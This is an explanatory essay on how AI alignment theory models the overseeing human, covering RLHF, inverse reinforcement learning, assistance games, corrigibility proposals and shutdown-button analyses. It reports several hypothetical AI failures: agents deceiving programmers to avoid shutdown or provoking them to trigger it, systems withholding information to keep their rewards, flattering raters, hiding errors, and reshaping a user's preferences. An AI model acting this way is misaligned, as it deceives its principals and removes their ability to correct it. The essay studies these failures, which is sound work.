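# How AI alignment research models the human in charge

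## What alignment theory needs from the human

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Its definitions of success refer to a person whose wishes the system should serve or whose corrections it should accept, so they include assumptions about what that person is like. These assumptions often lack detail. They tend to describe someone who knows what they want, keeps wanting it, can tell good work from bad, and is not changed by interacting with the system.

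*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an ordinary case that is difficult for this model of the human. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request for unhealthy food she makes from then on. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food.

"Do what Alice wants" does not settle which of her two instructions the assistant should follow. In the earlier one, she anticipated the later request and ruled it out, but she is presumably entitled to change her mind about dinner. Before deciding how the software should behave, its designer has to decide how to model Alice, whose later request could be a considered change of mind, the kind of lapse she was guarding against, or the result of something the assistant did in between.

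### A vocabulary from economics

An AI system's *principal* is the person or group it acts for. The term comes from economics, where a principal (an employer, a shareholder, a voter) hands decisions to an agent whose interests may differ from hers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the standard difficulties. Under moral hazard, the principal cannot see whether the agent's actions serve her. Under adverse selection, she cannot fully assess the agent's abilities or character before hiring him. Sometimes both can see what happened, but no court could verify it. The economist's remedy is a contract that gives the agent an incentive to do what the principal wants.

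*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI reward functions to contracts. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome, and the system learns to make that number as large as it can. In practice both have gaps. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the same few targets and never finish the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. People get by with incomplete contracts because culture and law supply the missing terms. A friend of Alice's, for example, would have a fair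 idea whether "unhealthy food" includes her birthday cake. To fill gaps in the same way, an AI system would have to acquire that background somehow.

The analogy with a human agent fails in one respect. A human agent has interests of his own, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal, so any conflict begins with a failure to specify that goal correctly. LaCroix concludes that a badly specified objective can be enough to create a principal-agent problem with an AI system, whereas conflicting interests between humans are not enough, since with full information on both sides the right contract can align even a selfish agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a conflict of interest does arise once training has begun under a wrong reward function, because a robot that predicts a rewrite of its rewards may withhold information to keep the old ones.

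Alignment research borrowed the vocabulary of principals and agents from economics, along with the assumption that the principal has an objective that doesn't change while the agent works. In the basic economic model, the principal may lack information or foresight, but the problem is always in the agent or the contract. The model doesn't cover an employee who earns a good review by persuading his employer to want less.

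Other human roles are similar to the principal's. An *overseer* is a person who checks, rates, approves or stops what an AI system does, often on somebody else's behalf. In AI companies' documents, an *operator* is a business that builds a product on a model. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the principals are Anthropic, the operators and the end users. The model is to give them different degrees of trust and weight. LaCroix would also allow principals to include people who are affected by a system but neither built it nor use it.

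The usual way to get human judgement into a reward function is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters compare outputs and mark the better one. Engineers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate a new output, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that raters typically answer a narrower question than what they would prefer as users, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Developers then pool the answers of many raters. So the overseers whose judgement shapes a chatbot are mostly strangers to the principal it will serve, and they are not asked what that principal wants.

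*Corrigibility* is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by its legitimate principals. It is supposed to help when reward functions go wrong. The original definition, in Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues' *Corrigibility* (2015), has four parts. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its principals' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the breakage. It must preserve its principals' power to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

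Even an assistant designed to be corrigible, meaning that it stays open to correction, depends on assumptions about the human in charge. Correction only helps if that person notices the fault and has something better in mind. A ban on manipulation also needs a model of the human, because it presupposes a difference between changing someone's mind fairly and changing it unfairly.

### Four assumptions about the person

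Four assumptions run through these methods. They are worth separating, because each can fail while the others hold, and the damage differs.

One assumption is that preferences are stable. In the standard mathematics, the system looks for the course of action with the highest expected total of R(s, a, s′), where R scores the step from situation s to situation s′ by way of action a. R does not depend on the date, so the same rule scores Alice's hamburger in January and in June. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls this the stationarity assumption and says it enters current methods in two ways. Developers pick a set of values or behaviours and hold it fixed as the target, or a personalised assistant takes the user's currently inferred preferences as the target. But people's preferences change, with or without AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that people adapt to what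 is available, discover what they enjoy, reflect, and deliberately try to change their tastes, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. If preferences change, the system may keep serving ones the person no longer has, or it may face the same person's earlier and later preferences with no rule for choosing between them, as Alice's assistant does.

The second assumption is that behaviour or feedback reveals what a person prefers. Suppose now that Alice wants to be healthy throughout, but orders fries because she has had a dreadful day. The assistant sees only the order. Methods that infer goals from behaviour usually allow for error, but they treat it as random noise, which tends to average out as data accumulate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. People respond to how options are framed, weigh losses more heavily than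 gains and misjudge small probabilities, and more data of the same kind will not cancel a consistent bias. Asking people directly only partly helps, because what they say about an experience can depend on when they are asked. The resulting failure is misreading, in which the system treats a person's mistake as what they want and pursues it efficiently.

A person can also have steady wishes, report them honestly, and still be a poor judge of whether a piece of work meets them. Alice may approve a meal plan that is bad for her kidneys because she does not know what is in it. Alignment theory therefore also assumes that the overseer is competent. When she is not, she approves work she should reject, and training rewards whatever looks good to her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that raters cannot be counted on to mark down outputs that weaken oversight, because users prefer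 fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when these make them less sceptical and encourage them to rely on the machine too much. If this holds generally, ratings are least reliable at catching outputs that weaken oversight, which is the fault that most needs catching.

The last assumption is that the system doesn't change the person. In Carroll and colleagues' second version of Alice's story, her assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging healthy habits, so it ignores her original request and routinely supports her in eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what happened, though the Alice who made the request might have found it horrifying.

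A system can exert undue influence without malice. If its score depends on how the person feels at the end, changing the person is one way to score highly, and may well be the easiest. Carroll and colleagues see the same incentive in RLHF for language models, where a model can win a rater's vote by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects human agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what people come to want. Soares and colleagues argue that adding a penalty for manipulation to the system's goal is not enough, because the underlying incentive remains and the system has reason to look for ways of affecting people's beliefs that the penalty's definition of manipulation misses.

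Few researchers would probably defend all four assumptions as a description of anybody they know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even proponents of the preference-based approach list preference change and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour among its problems. Yet *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), itself a critique, still describes the approach as the dominant technical paradigm. Researchers disagree about when the simplification is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for bounded systems in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know roughly how they would trade cost against quality, and they think it reasonable to treat preferences as static over short interactions. That seems right. Alice's assistant only buys food, but her case falls outside these limits because her standing instruction has to last longer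 than her resolve.

### What the system should aim at

Even a designer with a full account of Alice would have to decide which fact about her the assistant should track. The candidates are her instructions, her intentions, her preferences (which come in two distinct kinds), her interests, and values. The assistant would respond differently to her request for fast food depending on which of these it tracked.

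| Target | What the system goes by | When Alice asks for fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The words she used | Her two orders conflict, so it needs a further rule, such as "the latest order wins" |
| Intentions | What she meant by those words | Refuse, if she meant the first order for moments like this one |
| Revealed preferences | What her choices show | Order it, all the more readily if she has often done so before |
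| Informed preferences | What she would choose with the facts and clear reasoning | Depends on a prediction about a better-informed Alice |
| Interests | What is good for her, whatever she thinks | Probably steer her towards something else |
| Values | What ought to be done, by her own or her society's moral standards | Weigh her health against her right to decide for herself |

Roughly, systems further down the table depend less on what Alice says and more on someone else's judgement about her. If a system follows instructions literally, the person giving them must foresee everything. A system that serves Alice's interests can tolerate her being confused or reckless, but someone has to determine what those interests are, and they can be wrong or overbearing. Companies do not always pick one row. Anthropic rejects "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness and wants its models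 to care about people's deep interests and intentions, while also treating them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. Those aims usually agree, but in Alice's case they may not.

A narrower definition avoids the choice of target. Under *intent alignment*, a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill, so an assistant that orders a dish Alice dislikes because it guessed wrong about her taste still counts as aligned. This usefully separates the problem of getting a machine to try at all from the problem of working out which course is right. But the definition leaves "what that person wants" unanalysed, and every row of the table is a possible reading of that phrase.

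Alignment theory has four main views of the human in charge. The first treats her words and actions as evidence of fixed preferences, which the system has to infer. An example is the assistance game, a model in which a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows. The second treats her as an authority, whose orders and corrections count because of her position. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* puts this view into practice by ranking instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The third would have the system aim at what she would want with more knowledge, time and clear thought. *Position* (2026) comes close to this view when it argues for aligning AI with what people aspire to on reflection instead of with their aggregated preferences. The fourth treats her as someone who changes, partly under the system's influence, so a theory of alignment has to say which changes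 the system may bring about and which of her successive selves it should serve.

Most of the formal work behind these views models a single human. When several people disagree, even a perfect model of each person would not settle how to combine their preferences or what would be fair.

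## The human as evidence of fixed preferences

A colleague who has eaten lunch with Alice for a year knows roughly what she likes, even though she sometimes orders in a hurry or misreads the menu. One view in alignment theory formalizes this inference by treating Alice's choices and ratings as noisy evidence about a fixed reward function.

The best argument for this view is that the obvious alternative, writing the reward function by hand, is worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a reward for that in terms of the robot's sensors, but most people can recognise a scrambled egg. An error in a hand-written function also remains until somebody fixes it, whereas an estimate of what people want can improve as evidence comes in.

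### From behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell (2000) set out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a person's behaviour, assumes that it is optimal, and searches for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Copying the behaviour would be simpler, but a reward function carries over better to new circumstances. A system that has memorised Alice's drive to work cannot adapt when a road closes, while one that has learned that she wants to arrive quickly and dislikes motorways can plan another route.

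However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that scores every outcome zero makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever Alice did. Ng and Russell describe the full set of functions that fit, then use a rule of thumb to choose one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the behaviour is not evidence for that function over the others that fit.

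Real people do not behave optimally either. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled driving and navigation data, which are full of imperfect choices, by giving each possible decision a probability. The most common model of this type in alignment research is *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is the value the person expects from choice c, and β measures how rational she is. If β is zero, she chooses at random. When β is large, she picks the best option almost every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the model, list several arguments in its favour. One is that it can be derived as a model of someone who has to spend energy to find out which option is best.

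With only two options, the formula becomes P(A over B) = sigmoid(β × (U(A) − U(B))), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If Alice picks soup over a sandwich 73% of the time, the gap in value is ln(0.73/0.27)/β, or about 1/β. A designer who assumes β = 1 would infer that soup is better for Alice by 1, while one who assumes β = 5 would infer a gap of only 0.2. The inferred strength of her preference therefore depends partly on how reliably the designer assumes she chooses.

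This does no harm when all of Alice's values come from the same kind of choice, because a different β rescales them all by the same factor, so the best option stays the same. It matters when the system compares those values with something else. If the soup costs more to deliver, and the designer has fixed the extra cost at 0.5, the assistant should order the soup under β = 1 and the sandwich under β = 5. The same problem arises when a system pools careful choices with hurried ones, or ratings from two people who took different amounts of care.

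### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in having a machine watch people, learn their reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watched people have their morning coffee would learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the human's reward instead of its own. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has been left on the heat, and a robot that only watches cannot ask.

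Their alternative is the *assistance game*, with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human's reward parameters, θ, are drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state of the world, s, and the human chooses an action, a_H, while the robot chooses an action, a_R. They observe each other's action and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). An optimal pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. θ is defined as "static", so it stays the same throughout the game.

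The robot learns about θ by Bayes' rule. After each human action, it multiplies its previous belief in every candidate θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted that way. The Boltzmann formula is a common choice for that probability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the update therefore depends on Alice's whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

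An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the human may want to teach the robot. Alice and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Alice goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than the 1.00 she would get from one of each. But if she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is maximising the value of her own turn will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

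Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person does what is best for her at the time, but this can fail even for a perfectly rational person. In simulations with 500 different reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The robot did best when it assumed a middling level of rationality. It learned nothing when it treated the demonstration as random, and when it treated the demonstration as flawless, too many reward functions predicted the same behaviour. Some noise helps show how strong a preference is, because a flawless chooser would pick soup every time whether she preferred it slightly or enormously.

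### The preference model behind RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback narrows the human's part to comparing. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and marked the better one. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is modelled as

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the total reward that the reward model gives to a clip. This is the two-option Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1. It also resembles the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make slips even when one clip is obviously better. For language models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training also keeps the system close to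 a reference model while it pursues the learned reward.

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an instance of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. The methods still differ in what the human and the AI each do.

| Method | Who knows the goal | Who acts | What the system maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The person being observed | The person, and later the system on its own | The reward inferred from her behaviour |
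| Assistance game | The human; the robot starts with a range of possibilities | Both, in the same environment | The human's actual reward, averaged over what it might be |
| RLHF | The rater, who reveals it through comparisons | The system; the rater only judges | The reward model's score, learned from what raters preferred |

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, base their case against RLHF on the last column. A system that maximises predicted approval can raise its score by fooling a rater. In an assistance game the score depends on θ, so giving the human a false impression doesn't raise it.

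### Why defenders accept the simplification

Treating people as noisy but consistent lets a system learn from little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, with feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone having to write down what a backflip is.

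Random errors also cancel out. If β = 1 and Alice chooses soup 73% of the time, the estimate of the gap would have a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 lunches and about 0.02 after 10,000. This holds only if her errors are independent and the model describes them correctly.

The assistance game is harder to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a planning problem for one agent that cannot see part of the state, which is much easier than the general problem for two players but still difficult. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version that repeats over many rounds in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Over time, these algorithms guarantee about 63% of the best joint performance, and the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. The guarantee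 requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which few users would do.

This effort gives defenders a machine with a reason to ask the person what they want. If the assistant is certain that Alice wants soup, asking her only wastes her time. If it is unsure, her answer could change what it does, so it can weigh the value of asking against the interruption. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person turn it off.

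RLHF can use uncertainty too, but usually to choose what raters see during training. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although this made results worse on some tasks. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) develops the idea for language models and claims it could reduce the data needed by a factor of a thousand compared with RLHF on a fixed set of comparisons. Neither method gives the finished assistant a reason to check with Alice before ordering.

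### The Minecraft experiment

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a human build a house without seeing the human's plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose one whenever either does so incorrectly.

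A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the human's goal and next move, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

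The experiment supports the assistance game, but it also gives direct evidence against the Boltzmann model usually used for the human in it. Training the assistants required a simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained one simulated builder by a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and predicted people's actions very badly. Simulated builders that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning. Assistants trained with purely reward-maximising builders, including the near-Boltzmann one, performed worst when tested across all the simulated humans.

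With the best simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% and saved around four actions. Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers, without being told which was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed other incorrect ones.

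The comparison covered only fine-tuning, the first stage of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the later stages because it was unclear how a rater could judge single actions, such as whether a step left was better than a step up. The experiment also gave every participant a fixed goal and displayed it on the screen. It is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from someone who has one, but it does not show how often people have such goals.

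### Assistance games against preference training

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses language models and comes closer to a test against preference training. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected benefit of asking, minus the burden on the user, is higher than the expected benefit of acting at once.

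In a simulated kitchen, the system had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when it could consult examples of other users' preferences, and about 50% when it could not. The rival method, which used direct preference optimisation, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR did with examples. Direct preference optimisation is a relative of RLHF that trains a model on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Here the rival learned to imitate a teacher that could see the hidden preferences, so the result is weak evidence about RLHF with human raters.

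In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, which is sensible if corrections take little effort, while the other methods asked more. Reasoning models did not develop this judgement by thinking for longer, and at higher settings they asked for very few clarifications. All the users in these experiments were language models with a fixed intention, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say trials with real people are an important next step.

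### What the model leaves out

Systematic errors, such as Alice's habit of ordering fries after a dreadful day, do not average out. Each time she does it, the system becomes more confident that she values fries, and it cannot establish from her behaviour alone that ordering them was a mistake.

The assumption about what raters are comparing may also be wrong. The standard formula assumes they compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested an alternative in which people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. On 1,812 human comparisons, the alternative had a prediction error of 0.573, against 0.620 for the standard model. Random guessing would score 0.693, so neither is very accurate. If the formula is wrong about what raters compare, a reward model trained with it will be inaccurate even when their answers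 are consistent.

A model with a fixed θ also treats a change of mind as noise. Suppose Alice chooses salad over fries 90% of the time in spring and 10% of the time in autumn, with equally many meals in each season. The pooled figure is 50%, so the inferred gap is zero and the system infers no preference, even though she had a clear one in each season.

The pairwise formula also assumes that the rater responded to what actually happened. If one coding assistant fixes a bug and another hides the error message, a rater who sees only a screen without errors may rate them equally, or prefer the one that finished sooner. The original assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that both players see the full state of the world. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose training against a simulated user, with a separate judge that knows the task and can run tests the user never sees.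 *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses a similar method for a small language model, and reports better results with much less computation when the reward comes from the simulated user instead of a separate judge. That trade-off may be worthwhile for ordinary conversations, but it again rewards the assistant for what the user believes about its work.

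## The human as an authority to be obeyed

An assistant that treats Alice's choices as evidence of what she wants has less reason to let her overrule it once it is confident that it knows what she wants, and it may keep ordering dinner after she tells it to stop. According to a second view in alignment theory, the assistant should stop because Alice's position entitles her to stop it, even if she has misread the menu.

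Treating the human as an authority to be obeyed is meant to work when the designer's model of the human is wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, without specifying what produces it. The programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by saying that they are dissatisfied. The system would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about which drug works best, but it has no reason to doubt the goal itself, which is where the programmers made their mistake.

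### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written one goal for ordinary work, which may contain errors, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five demands:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
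2. It has no incentive to prevent that.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The obvious design scores the agent on its work if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. Its behaviour then depends on how many points shutting down is worth. Suppose the work is worth 10 points and the programmers are 50% likely to press. By giving up one point's worth of work, the agent can either deceive them, which cuts the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

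| Points for shutting down | Work honestly | Deceive the programmers | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

When shutting down is worth little to the agent, it deceives people to stay on. When shutting down is worth a lot, the agent does best by getting itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do deliberate harm to bring this about. In this example, the agent works honestly when staying on and shutting down are worth the same, but it is hard to keep their values equal. If the agent wins the lottery, for instance, it has more to lose by shutting down.

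A technique called *utility indifference* restores the balance by adding a correction to the shutdown score for each first action, a:

correction(a) = E[work score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

Here E is the expected value. With the correction, both outcomes are always worth the same to the agent, so it won't give up any work just to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button. However, Soares and colleagues prove that it chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button.

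This causes two failures. First, if the agent writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even a tiny delay to make the machinery stop on command, so it fails the fourth demand. Second, the agent arranges its own shutdown after bad news, as if that could prevent the bad news. For example, if a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, just watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Similarly, if the programmers tend to press the button after something the agent counts as good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency.

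Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five demands. They proved that particular ways of combining two goals fail, and they suggest a solution may have to abandon goal maximisation altogether. Even the shutdown goal is difficult to write, because if an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

### Staying correctable

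Paul Christiano's blog post *Corrigibility* (2017) is more optimistic because it proposes a different kind of agent, one that serves its principal's short-term preferences. These normally include being able to correct the agent. When Alice, the principal, presses the button, the agent turns off because that is what she wants at that moment, and it can predict this without a detailed model of her values. Christiano also thinks it is easier to predict that she would object to being misled than to devise a plan for misleading her.

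Christiano argues that a corrigible system would help to keep itself correctable. An agent with its own goals would usually build successors that share them, along with any errors. A corrigible agent with a slightly wrong idea of Alice's wishes still knows that she would prefer a more accurate one, so it helps her to improve it and builds successors that do the same. He calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts close enough to corrigibility moves closer. By contrast, if a system accepts correction only as a means to long-term values it shares with her, a small disagreement about those values could make them adversaries. He sees the same danger in the assistance game, because the machine's model of how people reveal their values will inevitably be somewhat wrong.

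Christiano describes the argument as informal and grants that a system that has learned to be corrigible may fail in situations unlike its training. The argument also depends on Alice continuing to want faults fixed. In the story where her assistant soothes her worries about her health, she ends up content with the assistant. A system that serves her short-term preferences would then have little reason to correct its faults.

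### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes training a system to be corrigible and nothing else. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a model whose overriding objective is to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it. Harms expects corrigibility to be easier to learn than human values because it is simpler. Like Christiano, he relies on a nearly corrigible system helping people to correct its remaining flaws.

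His overview of the proposal, *0. CAST*, also advises against training corrigibility as one desirable property among many. He worries that a model trained to be both ethical and corrigible would learn only an approximation of ethics. It might then protect that approximation from revision, if necessary by being dishonest with the people trying to revise it.

A purely corrigible system would check that its principal understood an order and then carry it out. Harms accepts that it would do this even if the order were to build a biological weapon. The system's safety therefore depends almost entirely on who the principal is. Harms suggests a small group, perhaps five people chosen by governments for their wisdom and stability, whose consensus would count as the principal's will. Ordinary users would not be principals, so Alice would probably not be the principal of her own assistant. The system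 would help users because the principal had told it to, and within limits the principal had set.

When a principal changes her mind, Harms's system treats the change as a new instruction. Even if it knows what she wants deep down, it shouldn't act on that knowledge until she tells it to. His formal measure of a principal's power reflects this by drawing her possible values from a fixed range instead of using the system's best guess about them, so the system has to stay responsive whatever she comes to value. If Alice were the principal, her assistant would presumably remind her of her earlier request and, if she insisted, order the fast food. This handles a change of mind that she reaches on her own. But if the system simply does what she wants at each moment, she is protected from being changed by it only as long as she wants that protection.

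About a year after publishing the proposal, Harms announced that his formal measure had a disastrous flaw. The measure drew two sets of values at random, treated the second as the principal's own, and judged every outcome by the first. The score was how well things went when the principal's actions expressed the first set, minus how well they went when her actions expressed the second. A system could therefore score highly by obeying her when her actions did not match her values, and by making the world as bad as possible when they did. Since people's actions usually match their values, a real principal would get the bad outcome. Harms considered several repairs and discarded the formula.

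He also became less optimistic about correcting systems that behave almost corrigibly. Such a system may still need an entirely different architecture to become fully corrigible, and a large redesign could undo the progress already made. He now expects visible signs of trouble to disappear well before the underlying faults do, unless researchers have a much better theory of how minds work. He credits Jeremy Gillen with persuading him that almost corrigible systems are harder to correct than he had thought. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen doubts that an early attempt at the proposal would make a superintelligent system behave better.

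Harms still considers corrigibility the most promising target, but there is very little evidence either way. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, the idea had led to essentially no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.

### Ranked safety values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single score with five separate ones. He first proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' demands in every environment of a certain type. These environments contain a shutdown action, a way for the agent to rewrite its own rewards, and disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores as slightly good. His agent then has five values, in this order:

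1. Wait for the principal's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Send only true messages.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for breaching the safety values. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the five weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, its first score drops from +1 to −1, which loses it 86 points. The most it could gain is 44 from truthfulness, 21 from caution and 20 from the task, for a total of 85. Waiting does not lower its off-switch score, so the agent waits.

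The agent waits for Alice's approval no matter how much it knows or how erratic her answers are. In the assistance game, by contrast, the agent defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants. How far a system should defer to someone who makes mistakes is a separate mathematical question. Nayebi also proves that waiting for approval and doing good are independent. If Alice approves every plan without reading it, the agent can satisfy the safety conditions and still do more harm than good on average.

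To prove that people benefit, he has to assume what he calls vigilance, which means that the overseer switches the agent off whenever, given what she knows, that would be better than letting it act. Switching it off must also be harmless on average. The design therefore guarantees that the agent obeys, but its obedience benefits people only if the overseer is competent.

Nayebi's truthfulness rule does not fully protect against manipulation. It penalises any false statement, but an agent can still mislead by leaving out a plan's drawbacks. The proofs allow for errors in the scores the agent learns, but the upper limit they place on the chance of failure rises with those errors. Accurate scores remain difficult to build. Nayebi says that current measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and that agents working for several hours will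 need richer data.

### Who holds the authority

The formal models specify in advance who has authority. In Soares and colleagues' model it is "the programmers", and in Nayebi's it is one human who answers yes or no. In practice, several people may have a claim to authority. One example, from the discussion below Christiano's post, is an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. The AI can't accept correction from either party, because that party could then cancel its own obligations. One suggestion is to let a court correct the AI, but someone would then have to decide how to set up the court.

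AI companies have to decide whose instructions their deployed models should follow. Under the constitution Anthropic published in 2026, Claude should generally trust Anthropic more than operators, and operators more than users. Claude should treat an operator much like a reasonably trusted employer, and follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. The order isn't strict. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Claude should also refuse a seriously unethical request from Anthropic, and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company.

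Anthropic gives its own official processes the final say on questions of safety and oversight. It bases this authority on its position as the company legally responsible for training and overseeing the model, and disclaims any special wisdom.

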